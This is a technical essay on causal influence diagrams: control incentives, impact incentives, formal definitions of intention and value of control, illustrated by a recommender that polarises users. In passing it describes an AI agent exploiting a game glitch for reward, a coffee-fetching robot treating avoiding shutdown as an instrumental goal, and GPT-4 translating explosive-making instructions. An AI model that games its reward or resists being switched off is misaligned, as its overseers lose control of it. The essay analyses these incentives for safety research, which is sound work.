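|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carey and colleagues, 2020 | Control incentive | Some context, which may depend on the policy | Some decision, which may depend on the policy | One variable |
| Everitt and colleagues, 2021 | Instrumental control incentive | Fixed in advance | Not specified | One variable |
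| Farquhar and colleagues, 2022 | Instrumental control incentive | Fixed in advance | Not specified | One variable, which may stand for a set |
| Carey's thesis, 2024 | Instrumental control incentive | Fixed in advance | Not specified | A set of variables |

The 2020 version lets both d and the context vary from policy to policy. Unlike varying d, varying the context makes no difference in a problem with one decision. A policy chooses separately in each context, and it is optimal if it makes a best choice in every context that can occur. If each context had a best choice that did not depend on its influence on X, a policy made up of those choices would be optimal and would not depend on X anywhere, so there would be no control incentive in the 2020 sense. If there is one, every best choice in at least one context must depend on X. A control incentive therefore exists exactly when there is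 an instrumental control incentive, as defined above, in at least one possible context.

The 2021 definition is more informative because it identifies the context in which the incentive arises. For the recommender that observes each user's group, the 2020 definition assigns an incentive on opinion to the problem as a whole, while the 2021 definition assigns it to the 60% of users who are polarised only by political posts.

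The definition applies to sets without a new formula because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, a set of random variables is the same thing as one random variable whose values are sets. When X is a set, we evaluate U_{X_d} by giving all its members their values under d at once. But the incentives on single variables do not determine the incentive on the set, as two small examples show.

In one example, a company decides whether to announce a sale by both email and text message, and a customer buys if either arrives. Sending the messages earns 1 and not sending them earns 0. Either message would still bring the customer in if the other were missing, so there is no incentive on either message alone. If both were missing, the company would lose the sale, so there is an incentive on the pair, which someone checking one variable at a time would miss.

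In the other example, a factory chooses standard A or B for both a plug and its socket. The product is worth 5 if the two fit together and nothing otherwise, and choosing standard B saves 1 in costs. The factory chooses B and earns 6. If only the plug followed standard A, the product would be worthless and the factory would earn only the saving of 1. The same is true of the socket, so there is an incentive on each part. If both parts followed standard A, they would still fit, and the factory would keep the saving because it comes directly from the decision, which is still B. The total would again be 6, so there is no incentive on the pair.

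### The graph condition

The arrows alone are enough to rule out some incentives. A diagram permits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision D through X to a utility node U, where X may itself be U. Without such a path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect utility, so U_{X_d} always equals U and there is no incentive. In Carey and colleagues' online lecture example, attendance lies on a path from the decision to test results, so the diagram permits an incentive on it. The diagram permits no incentive on student illness, because the lecturer's decision does not affect it. To prove the converse, they construct a model for any diagram that has such a path. The decision is 0 or 1, each variable along the path copies the one before it, and all other variables are 0. The optimal decision is 1 and gives a utility of 1, but if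 X took its value under d = 0, the utility would be 0. This proves that some set of functions for the diagram produces an incentive, but the actual functions may not. The examples with keen and weary users and with equally popular puzzles both have the path from posts through opinion to clicks, and neither has an incentive.

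## Means, side effects and costs

Everitt and colleagues call the incentive "instrumental" because controlling the variable is a tool for achieving utility. They contrast such control with side effects, which their definition excludes. Two more sets of invented payoffs for the recommender test this. As before, political posts polarise a user with probability 0.8 and apolitical posts with probability 0.2.

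**Payoff table B**

| | User polarised | User not polarised |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts | 8 | 8 |
| Apolitical posts | 6 | 6 |

**Payoff table C**

| | User polarised | User not polarised |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts | 7 | 10 |
| Apolitical posts | 3 | 6 |

The only optimal policy under both tables is to always show political posts, so the recommender polarises 80% of its users, as it does under table A.

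### Influence that earns nothing

In table B, clicks depend only on the posts, so there is no instrumental control incentive on opinion. The extra polarisation is a side effect of showing the posts that get the most clicks. This could happen with a recommender if the most persuasive posts happened to be the ones users wanted to click on anyway.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives an example with the same structure. Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob knows this will happen, but his utility doesn't depend on the car, so he would be just as well off if it survived. The definition of a control incentive excludes such effects even when every optimal policy produces them. The exclusion doesn't depend on how large or harmful the effect is; table B leads to exactly as many polarised users as table A.

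### Influence that costs something

The averages for table C are:

- Political posts: 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 10 = 7.6
- Apolitical posts: 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.4
- Political posts with the opinions that apolitical posts would produce: 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.4

There is an instrumental control incentive on opinion because 9.4 differs from 7.6, even though influencing opinion loses clicks, as it did in the earlier example of political posts that polarised users. Here polarisation removes 3 clicks per user whichever posts are shown, and the recommender would gain 1.8 clicks per user if its posts stopped polarising people.

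That loss is the same for both kinds of post, so, unlike in table A, the direct effect of switching to apolitical posts (−4) and the indirect effect (+1.8) add up to the total effect (−2.2).

A decision's influence on a variable also lowers utility in the trolley problem, a standard case of a side effect in moral philosophy. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can throw a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one man. Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, give the bystander a utility of 5 for saving the five and −1 for the man's death. Throwing the switch is then worth 4, and we can set the value of doing nothing at 0. If the bystander threw the switch but the man survived, as he would if the bystander did nothing, the utility would be 5. Because 5 differs from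 4, the bystander has an instrumental control incentive on the man's death. A bystander who did not care whether the man died would have no such incentive.

So the formula leaves out only the side effects that don't affect utility. It counts the ones the decision-maker would prefer to avoid, which "a tool for achieving utility" wrongly describes. Ward and colleagues more accurately write that optimal policies would "benefit (or suffer)" from the control. The 2024 thesis that extends Everitt and colleagues' paper describes the change in utility as a decrease, which is also narrower than the formula.

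Replacing ≠ with < would remove the incentives in table C and on the man's death but keep the one in table A. A variable's label could still depend on which alternative the decision is compared with. Suppose more polarisation always means more clicks, and the best posts polarise users moderately. Their influence on opinion is a benefit compared with posts that polarise nobody, but a shortfall compared with posts that polarise people strongly.

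### Impact incentives

The thesis also defines a broader concept, the impact incentive, which covers side effects. It requires a baseline policy π′, a measure δ of the distance between two values of a variable W, and a threshold c above zero. There is an impact incentive on W if, for every optimal policy π,

E[δ(W^π, W^π′)] > c

Here W^π is the value of W under policy π, and the exogenous variables are the same for both policies. The printed definition also requires the distance to exceed c "for some assignment" of the exogenous variables, which is hard to reconcile with taking an average. The calculations below use the average.

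The printed definition has a more serious mistake. It restricts W to variables that are not downstream of the decision. The decision cannot affect those variables, so the distance would always be zero and no impact incentive could exist. The theorem that follows requires W to be downstream of the decision, which is evidently what the definition should allow.

For the recommender, let the baseline be to show everyone apolitical posts, and let δ be 1 if a user's opinion differs between the baseline and the optimal policy and 0 if it doesn't. In the first version of the model, political posts change the opinions of the 60% of users whom only political posts polarise, so the average distance is 0.6. The optimal policy and its effect on opinions are the same in tables A, B and C, so each table has an impact incentive on opinion for any threshold below 0.6. Clicks affect this result only by determining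 which policy is optimal.

Under the other grouping, 80% of users are polarised only by political posts and 20% only by apolitical ones. Every user's opinion then differs between the two policies, so the average distance is 1. The control incentive in table A is the same under both groupings, but the impact incentive is not, because it compares each user with the same user under another policy. Comparing the overall shares of polarised users, 80% and 20%, would give the same result under both groupings. The thesis suggests this kind of comparison for impact penalties, which are terms added to a training objective to discourage such changes.

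The result also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is to show everyone political posts, the optimal policy changes nothing, so there is no impact incentive in any of the tables.

A diagram permits an impact incentive on W if and only if W and at least one utility node are both downstream of the decision. W does not need a path to the utility. If the decision did not affect utility, every policy would be optimal, including the baseline, which is at zero distance from itself. To show that the condition is sufficient, the proof uses a model in which the decision is 0 or 1, and W and the utility both equal the decision. The optimal decision is 1, which gives W a different value than a baseline of 0 does.

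Every diagram that permits a control incentive on a variable therefore permits an impact incentive on it too. A particular model can still have the first without the second, although the thesis describes impact incentives as applying to any variable with a control incentive. In the café example, a friend follows a message to one of two cafés. Because the cafés are equally good, every policy is optimal, including any baseline we choose, so there is a control incentive on the friend's destination but no impact incentive. If instead one decision is strictly best in a context and there is a control incentive on X, some alternative d would change X in at least some cases. A baseline that chooses d in that context then gives an impact incentive on X, provided the threshold is low enough.

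### Intention and the trolley problem

Impact incentives include both means and side effects without distinguishing between them. Definitions of intention try to make that distinction. There is no agreed formal definition, and *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reports that a standard textbook on multiagent systems calls the search for one "the road to hell". Several proposals, however, use a causal model, a utility and a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, as control incentives do.

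Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues first find the optimal policy in an influence diagram. They then identify the best outcome that the decision-maker can foresee under that policy, meaning the one with the highest product of utility and probability. They define the intention as a minimal set of nodes, with their values in this outcome, whose removal from the diagram would change the optimal policy.

If we remove the nodes for the man on the side track, the bystander still throws the switch, so the man's death is unintended. If we remove the nodes for the five, the bystander leaves the switch alone, because acting carries a small penalty in the model. In a variant, the side track loops back to the main track, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. Without the collision, the bystander would have no reason to throw the switch. The bystander therefore intends the trolley to hit the man,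 but does not intend to kill him, because the plan would work equally well if he survived.

The researchers also compared the model with people's judgements. They showed 100 online participants 11 versions of the side-track story, varying the number of people on each track and whether one of them was the bystander's brother. In every version, participants were more likely to think that the bystander acted to save the people on the main track than to kill those on the side track. The model's predictions correlated at 0.97 with the participants' average answers, although the model had five adjustable parameters. With three parameters, the correlation was 0.95.

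Everitt and colleagues consider this concept more refined than their own because it picks out only the nodes that determine the optimal policy, but they object that its definition is not fully formal and may not apply to every diagram. In Table A, for example, clicks depend on posts and opinion together, so deleting the opinion node leaves the number of clicks for either kind of post undefined.

### Guaranteeing the effect

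Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) use an intervention instead of a deletion in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Roughly, someone intends to affect a variable if they would no longer prefer their action if its effect on that variable were guaranteed anyway. To check this, we take an alternative action, set the variable to the value it would have had under the chosen action, and see whether the alternative is now at least as good as the chosen one.

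In one example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis and going to jail is worth −200. Suppose the bomb carries a 5% risk of jail, so planting it is worth 100 − 10 = 90. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis could do nothing and get 100 instead of 90, so he intends to affect whether Rufus dies. If only Sibella's death were guaranteed, doing nothing would be worth 0 and he would still plant the bomb, so her death is a side effect.

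Now suppose that each death is worth 50. If one death were guaranteed, doing nothing would be worth only 50, which is less than 90. If both were guaranteed, it would be worth 100. Testing each death separately would therefore imply that Louis intends neither, so the definition considers sets of variables. Louis intends to affect every variable in a set if guaranteeing all their values would make the alternative good enough and guaranteeing only some of them would not. He therefore intends to affect both deaths.

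The answer can depend on which alternatives we consider, so the definition includes a reference set of actions. In another example, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Another job would have paid the same and pleased his parents. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend, but compared with taking the other job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way.

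In table A, the alternative is to show apolitical posts. If we guarantee the opinions that political posts would have produced, apolitical posts earn only 3.6 clicks, while political posts earn 8.8. Guaranteeing the clicks themselves would be enough, so opinions need not be guaranteed too. By this definition, the recommender intends to affect clicks but not opinions. Yet its political posts would earn only 5.2 clicks if they did not polarise people. The two results differ because polarisation is useful only in combination with political posts, and the test measures whether polarisation would be enough without them.

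### Taking the effect away

The thesis calls this form of intention additive intent, because it adds the effect to an inferior policy. It also proposes the reverse, subtractive intent, which takes the effect away from the optimal policy. Let π* be the optimal policy, π′ an inferior alternative, and X_π the value of X under policy π. For a single variable X, the conditions are:

- Additive intent: E_π′[U_{X_π*}] ≥ E_π*[U]
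- Subtractive intent: E_π*[U_{X_π′}] ≤ E_π′[U]

With additive intent, the inferior policy would perform as well as the optimal policy if it had the optimal policy's effect on X. With subtractive intent, the optimal policy would perform no better than the inferior policy if it had the inferior policy's effect on X. Both forms extend to minimal sets of variables, as in the example of Louis.

The table below applies both conditions to the recommender, with the polarisation probabilities still at 0.8 and 0.2. In the fourth row, clicks depend only on the user's opinion. In the last row, political posts get 10 clicks from any user, while apolitical posts get 12 from a polarised user and 2 from a user who isn't polarised.

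| Payoffs | Political posts | Political posts, opinions as after apolitical | Apolitical posts | Apolitical posts, opinions as after political | Control incentive | Subtractive intent | Additive intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table A | 8.8 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Table B | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 | No | No | No |
| Table C | 7.6 | 9.4 | 5.4 | 3.6 | Yes | No | No |
| Clicks depend only on opinion | 8.8 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 8.8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
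| Opinion matters only for apolitical posts | 10 | 10 | 4 | 10 | No | No | Yes |

Table A has subtractive intent because 5.2 is below 5.4, so political posts would not be worth showing without their effect on opinions. Table C has neither form of intent, which is consistent with polarisation being a cost there. The man's death on the side track is also a cost and has neither form. If he survived, throwing the switch would be worth 5, well above 0, and if he died anyway, doing nothing would be worth −1, well below 4.

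Additive intent gives the odd answer in the last row. If users were going to become polarised anyway, apolitical posts would earn as much as political ones, so the recommender counts as intending to polarise them. But it would lose nothing if its posts stopped polarising them. Additive intent shows that an effect would be a good enough substitute for the chosen action, which can be true even when the action's payoff doesn't depend on the effect.

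Subtractive intent is close to a legal test in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025). Under this test, a person intends an effect if, at the time of acting, they would consider the action a failure without it. If "failure" means doing no better than the alternative, then without polarisation, showing political posts would be a failure in table A and an even greater success in table C.

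The threshold makes subtractive intent stricter than a control incentive. If unpolarised users in table A clicked 5.5 times on apolitical posts instead of 6, apolitical posts would get 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 5.5 = 5 clicks, and political posts without their effect on opinions would still get 5.2. There would no longer be any subtractive intent, although the recommender would depend on polarisation for the same 3.6 clicks and the control incentive would be unchanged.

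The search for a minimal set can also leave out something the decision-maker clearly wants. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who studies, at a cost of 1, to get good grades worth 10, which lead to a job worth another 10. If the grades were guaranteed, the job would follow and the student would have no reason to study. If only the job were guaranteed, the student would still study, because not studying would earn 10 instead of 19. The smallest sufficient set therefore contains only the grades, and the student does not count as intending to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that the grades bring. Subtractive intent has the same problem, because studying would still be worth 9 without the job. The control incentive handles the case without an extra variable, because studying is worth 9 without the job and 19 with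 it.

In other cases, it helps to consider sets of variables. Suppose a company announces a sale by both email and text message, and either would bring the customer in. There is no control incentive on either message alone, but there is subtractive intent on both, because they belong to a minimal set without which the company would lose the customer's purchase.

### Intending a particular outcome

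An intention to affect a variable doesn't specify which value the decision-maker wants. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robotic surgeon that operates on a patient who has a low chance of surviving with surgery and no chance without it. The patient dies. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death. Control incentives also apply to variables, not to particular values of those variables.

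Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner deal with this by adding two conditions. To intend an outcome, the agent must intend to affect the variable, consider the outcome possible, and expect no other possible value of the variable to give more utility. Ward and colleagues find two faults with this definition, using the example of a recommender that gets utility when a user watches, and gets the most when the user falls asleep with the app running, which it cannot influence. Under this definition, the recommender intends the user to fall asleep, because that is the best possible outcome. It does not intend the user to watch, because that is only second best, even though it chose to show appealing content for that reason.

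Their own definition compares a policy with an alternative, as additive intent does, but guarantees outcomes only in chosen settings of the exogenous variables. An agent intentionally causes an outcome in a given setting if both belong to a minimal collection of outcomes and settings that would make the alternative at least as good. Under this definition, the recommender does not intentionally cause the sleeping user to watch, because that user would have watched whatever it did. More generally, the researchers prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision was an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's model of the world.

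Applied to table A and the first grouping of users, the definition implies that the recommender intentionally causes the clicks of the two groups that can be polarised, but not those of users whom nothing polarises. Apolitical posts earn 5.4 clicks on average, and political posts earn 8.8. For users whom either kind of post polarises, guaranteeing the clicks that political posts would get raises the apolitical average by 0.2 × 7 = 1.4. For users whom only political posts polarise, it raises the average by 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. Neither increase alone is enough to reach 8.8, but together they bring the average to 9.2. Users whom nothing polarises click 4 times on political posts and would have clicked 6 times on apolitical ones, so guaranteeing their clicks would lower the average.

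Definitions of intention use a model of what the agent believes, whereas definitions of control incentives use a model of how the world works. In an example that goes back to the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. Louis is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but did not intend to cause it by hitting the pedestrian, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. Similarly, a recommender whose model of users is wrong could have an intention without the corresponding control incentive, or the reverse.

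The law also recognises a broader kind of intention. Hal Ashton gives the example of someone who bombs a plane to collect insurance on it. The passengers' deaths are a side effect, but because they are almost certain, the law can treat them as indirectly intended. Ward and colleagues deliberately define only direct intent. A definition of indirect intent would have to include foreseen side effects, as impact incentives do.

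### How intention compares with control incentives

Ward and colleagues informally describe intention as concerning an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, and a control incentive as concerning whether optimal policies would benefit or suffer from the decision's control of a variable. They also prove that the graph condition is the same for both, a directed path from the decision through the variable to a utility node.

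They call this a key result and take it to show that their notion of intention corresponds to instrumental goals, the things an agent pursues as a means to something else. To fetch coffee, the robot in one of their examples must get beans, operate an espresso machine and avoid being switched off. Each step lies on a path from the robot's decision to its utility, and the robot intends each one because it could skip any step that was certain to happen anyway.

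The shared condition is weaker evidence of a correspondence than this suggests, because it shows only that the two concepts are possible in the same diagrams. All the payoffs in the table above fit a diagram with a path from posts through opinion to clicks, if we allow an arrow to have no effect. But Table A has a control incentive on opinion without additive intent, and the last row has the reverse.

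Subtractive intent matches control incentives more closely. If only one policy is optimal and there is subtractive intent on a single variable, removing the effect on that variable must lower utility, so there is a control incentive on it in at least one context. There can also be a control incentive without subtractive intent, either because the effect lowers utility, as in table C, or because removing it would eliminate only part of the optimal policy's advantage.

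### Inferring intention from behaviour

An AI system's beliefs are hard to examine, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition of intention. An experimenter guarantees an outcome and observes whether the system changes its policy, instead of calculating utilities. If the policy changes, and no smaller intervention would have changed it, the system behaviourally intended the outcome. This definition agrees with the belief-based one if the system acts optimally under every intervention and changes its policy only to gain utility. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), which uses the work to define deception, calls its account of intention "behavioral rather than mentalistic". That description fits the behavioural definition better than the belief-based one.

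Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural definition to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player tries to reach a coin. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still carried on to the end of the level, which suggests that getting the coin was not its reason for going there. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course to collect the coin, so by this test it had intended to get it. The researchers note that checking every minimal set of outcomes would be infeasible, so the first result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own.

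They also tested GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, with a few prompts. In one prompt, a user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to seek emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user to seek help. In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said the word, but continued if the user said "apple" instead. When the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first tried to elicit "monkey" and then moved on.

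These 2024 results are demonstrations and don't measure how often such intentions occur. The researchers themselves judged whether a reply had changed in meaning, and one of their examples shows how a prompt can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, this result would mean that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence, besides guaranteeing that the user had this knowledge, may have alerted GPT-4 to what the text was about or shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm.

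The test also has the limitation of additive intent, because it guarantees the effect instead of removing it. Suppose an experimenter applied it to the recommender in table A by giving users the opinions that political posts would produce. Political posts would earn 8.8 clicks and apolitical posts 3.6, so the recommender would keep showing political posts and the experimenter would find no intention to polarise. To find the dependence, the experimenter would have to give users the opinions that apolitical posts produce. Political posts would then earn 5.2 clicks and apolitical posts 5.4, and an optimal recommender would switch.

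## Why value of control is a different quantity

Mr Jones can't change the weather by watering his lawn, but he would be better off if he could choose the weather. Decision analysts call this benefit the value of control. It is the gain in maximum expected utility if a decision-maker could choose a variable's value as well as make its usual decision. The concept is older than the instrumental control incentive, and the two are easy to confuse because both relate a decision-maker's utility to its power over a variable.

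Everitt and colleagues let the decision-maker choose a new function g for X along with its policy. If U_g is the utility when g replaces X's own function, the value of control of X is

max_{π,g} E_π[U_g] − max_π E_π[U]

Their definition only covers whether this difference is positive. It is never negative, because the decision-maker could always keep the old function.

In table A, the recommender's best policy earns 8.8 clicks per user. If the recommender could also set users' opinions, it would polarise every user and earn 10. Control of opinions is therefore worth 1.2 clicks per user.

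The new function must have the same inputs as the old one, namely X's direct causes and its random input, and this restriction can change the value of control. In the earlier example, polarisation raises clicks from 8 to 11 for the keen half of users and lowers them from 8 to 5 for the weary half. If posts are the only direct cause of opinion, the new function can't depend on whether a user is keen or weary, so the value of control is zero. If the diagram also has an arrow from a user's type to their opinion, the new function could polarise only the keen users. That would raise the average from 8 clicks to 9.5, so the value of control would be 1.5.

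### From value of control to intervention incentives

Everitt and colleagues trace the concept to Shachter's *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (1986), which presented an algorithm for finding optimal policies directly from a diagram, and to a 1990 chapter by Matheson on using influence diagrams to value information and control. Value of information is the gain from observing a variable before deciding. It depends only on what the observation reveals, so the arrows in the diagram need no causal meaning. Value of control depends on what would happen if someone set the variable, so the arrows must be causal. Decision analysts were nonetheless slow to use causal language. Shachter and Heckerman, in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control* (2010), recall that causality had long been "taboo" in their field.

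An example in the appendix to the 2021 paper shows why the direction of the arrows matters. Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability, X always equals Y, and the utility is X + D, where the decision D is 0 or 1. The distribution of outcomes under any given policy is the same whether Y causes X or X causes Y. But setting Y to 1 raises the best expected utility from 1.5 to 2 if Y causes X, and leaves it at 1.5 if X causes Y.

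*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses value of control to analyse AI systems. Under its definition, a system has an "intervention incentive" on any variable whose value of control is positive. The main example is a system that recommends a calorie intake to maximise the user's fitness. The best intake depends on the user's physical activity, which the system can't observe, so it relies on the step count from a fitness tracker.

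This system could benefit from control by increasing physical activity, which would improve fitness directly, or by making the step count more accurate, which would improve the recommendation. As an invented example of the second, suppose activity is equally likely to be high or low, the step count indicates the right level 80% of the time, and a suitable recommendation is worth 1 and an unsuitable one 0. Without control, the best policy has an expected value of 0.8. If the system could choose how the step count depends on activity, it would make the count always correct and raise the expected value to 1, so control of the step count is worth 0.2.

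Dirty gym clothes are useful to observe because they are evidence of exercise. But the system would gain nothing by controlling them, since dirtying someone's clothes doesn't make the person fitter.

Physical activity and the step count both have positive value of control, but the recommendation affects neither, so the system has no instrumental control incentive on either.

### Powers the decision-maker lacks

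Carey and colleagues objected in 2020 that intervention incentives include events that a system cannot bring about. A chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if none of its moves could cause it. If a win is worth 1 and the program wins 60% of its games, the power to make opponents resign would be worth 0.4, but that value doesn't help predict which moves the program will choose. Carey and colleagues concluded that intervention incentives overstate the incentives that shape a policy, and proposed control incentives as an alternative.

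The 2019 paper had already acknowledged the difficulty, noting that we may wish gravity were weaker but can do little about it. It also argued for considering variables that seem out of reach, because a model only approximates reality and an agent may find a way to influence them that its designers missed. In a Super Mario game, for example, the right sequence of moves can make the game run arbitrary code, which an agent could in principle use to get a high reward without completing the game. Value of control can therefore help designers decide which variables to protect, but it is less suitable for predicting what an optimal policy will do if the model is correct.

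The same paper applies intervention incentives to the "counterfactual oracle", a safety proposal that depends on the difference between being able to control something and benefiting from controlling it. Suppose a question-answering system gets a reward for correct predictions. If it predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may lose confidence and cause the bankruptcy. Under the proposal, the operators toss a biased coin after each question. On heads, they read the answer but set the reward to 0. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and a machine later gives a reward of 1 if the answer was correct and −1 if it was not.

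| Arrangement | Does the outcome affect the reward? | Can the answer affect the outcome? | Positive value of control possible? | Instrumental control incentive possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People read every answer, and the reward depends on accuracy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heads: people read the answer, and the reward is 0 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Tails: nobody reads the answer, and the reward depends on accuracy | Yes | No | Yes | No |

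If the system answers tails and is right 70% of the time, its expected reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If it could also choose the outcome, its reward would be 1, so the value of control is 0.6. But its answer cannot influence the outcome, so there is no instrumental control incentive.

### Four cases

The oracle has no arrangement with an instrumental control incentive but no value of control. To find one, we have to look at the payoffs as well as the arrows. Four versions of the recommender, all with invented numbers, cover every combination:

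- **Both:** Table A, with the usual polarisation rates of 80% and 20%.
- **Value of control only:** The payoffs are those of table A, but O is now the opinion that users held before they saw any posts. Half of them are already polarised, whatever the recommender shows. Political posts earn 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 clicks and apolitical posts earn 4.5.
- **Incentive only:** The payoffs are again those of table A, but political posts polarise every user and apolitical posts polarise nobody. Political posts earn 10 clicks and apolitical posts earn 6.
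- **Neither:** In table B, clicks depend only on the posts.

Always showing political posts is the only optimal policy in each case.

| Case | Best policy | Best policy with control of opinion | Value of control | Political posts, opinions as after apolitical | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 8.8 | 10 | 1.2 | 5.2 | Yes |
| Value of control only | 7 | 10 | 3 | 7 | No |
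| Incentive only | 10 | 10 | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| Neither | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | No |

In the incentive-only case, the recommender already gives every user the opinion that earns the most clicks, so further control is worth nothing. But if its posts had the same effect on opinions as apolitical posts, it would earn 4 clicks per user instead of 10. So in a given model, neither an instrumental control incentive nor positive value of control implies the other. A designer who checked only for positive value of control would miss a recommender that polarises all its users to earn clicks.

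### A refinement at the level of graphs

This conflicts with how Everitt and colleagues, who introduced the concept, describe it. They call the instrumental control incentive a "refinement" of value of control, limited to variables that the decision can influence. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, similarly describes value of control as what an agent wants to control, and an instrumental control incentive as what it is "both interested and able to control". Both descriptions suggest that every variable with the incentive also has positive value of control.

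A diagram permits positive value of control on X if and only if a directed path from X to a utility node remains after we remove the arrows into the decision from observations that an optimal policy can ignore. In the fitness example, one such observation is an estimate of walking distance calculated from the step count alone, which adds no information beyond the step count.

An instrumental control incentive on X requires a path from the decision through X to a utility node. The part of this path after X can't pass through the decision, because X is downstream of the decision and the graph has no loops. Removing arrows into the decision therefore doesn't break that part of the path. So if a diagram permits an instrumental control incentive on X, it also permits positive value of control on X. The reverse holds whenever X is downstream of the decision.

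But a diagram permits a property if at least one model that fits it has that property, and different models may be needed for the two properties. The proofs in the 2021 paper use different ones:

- The proof that an incentive is possible uses the model in which each variable on the path copies the one before it and the best decision earns 1. Since every variable in the earlier version of this proof is 0 or 1, no control over X could earn more.
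- To show that positive value of control is possible when the path from X to utility avoids the decision, X is always 0 and the later variables copy it. Setting X to 1 raises the utility from 0 to 1. The decision has no effect on X, so there is no instrumental control incentive. The printed proof says that there is one, evidently by mistake for positive value of control.

Each model is therefore an example of one property without the other.

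Carey's thesis gives a model in which the decision D is 0 or 1, W = D and U = W + D, and says that W has both an instrumental control incentive and positive value of control. The incentive exists because the best decision, D = 1, gives a utility of 2, and would give only 1 if W had the value it takes when D = 0. But if W can only be 0 or 1, the best policy already achieves the maximum utility, so control of W is worth nothing. If W could also be 2, control would be worth 1, even though no decision sets W to 2.

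A variable can also be useful to control and open to influence without having an instrumental control incentive. Suppose the recommender's users can be moderate, partisan or fanatical. Political posts make them partisan, apolitical posts leave them moderate, and neither makes them fanatical. Political posts get 8 clicks from moderates and partisans but 12 from fanatics, while apolitical posts get 6 from anyone. If the recommender could set opinions directly, it would make everyone fanatical and get 12 clicks instead of 8, so control of opinions is worth 4 clicks. Its posts influence opinions, but political posts get 8 clicks whether users are partisan or moderate, so the recommender gains nothing from that influence.

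### Extra power and existing influence

Value of control is what additional power over a variable would be worth, while an instrumental control incentive concerns what the decision-maker's existing influence over it contributes. As that influence grows, the two can move in opposite directions. The next table keeps the payoffs of table A and the assumption that apolitical posts polarise 20% of users, but varies how many users political posts polarise.

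| Polarised by political posts | Best policy | Value of control | Loss if opinions were as after apolitical posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 8.8 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 4.8 |

As political posts polarise users more reliably, the recommender would gain less from further control and depend more on the influence it already has.

The decision-maker can also change its policy when value of control is calculated, whereas the test for an instrumental control incentive keeps the policy fixed. Suppose apolitical posts in table A got 15 clicks from a polarised user instead of 3. They would average 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.8 clicks, so political posts would still be optimal at 8.8. But a recommender that controlled opinions would polarise everyone and show them apolitical posts. Control would then be worth 6.2 clicks instead of 1.2. The loss from removing the influence of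 political posts would still be 3.6, because it doesn't depend on how many clicks apolitical posts get.

Value of control and instrumental control incentives are more closely connected when influence lowers the payoff. In table C, the recommender gets 7.6 clicks and would get 9.4 without its influence on opinions. With control of opinions, it could match that 9.4, or get 10 by leaving nobody polarised. Control is therefore worth 2.4 clicks, more than the 1.8 it would gain from losing its influence. Whatever the payoffs, this recommender could always choose the function that gives users the opinions apolitical posts would produce. So if its influence reduces its clicks, value of control must be positive, and only a beneficial influence can create an incentive without value of control.

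If the recommender in table A can observe each user's group, the two properties even apply to different people. Its best policy then gets 9.2 clicks on average, and controlling opinions would raise this to 10.

| Group observed | Share of users | Best policy | With control of opinion | Gain from control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarised by either kind of post | 0.2 | 10 | 10 | 0 | No |
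| Polarised by political posts only | 0.6 | 10 | 10 | 0 | Yes |
| Polarised by neither | 0.2 | 6 | 10 | 4 | No |

The value of control is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 clicks, all of them from users whose opinions the posts can't change. The recommender has an instrumental control incentive only for the 60% of users it can polarise, and it already gets as many clicks from them as it can.

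## Training an agent to disregard one path

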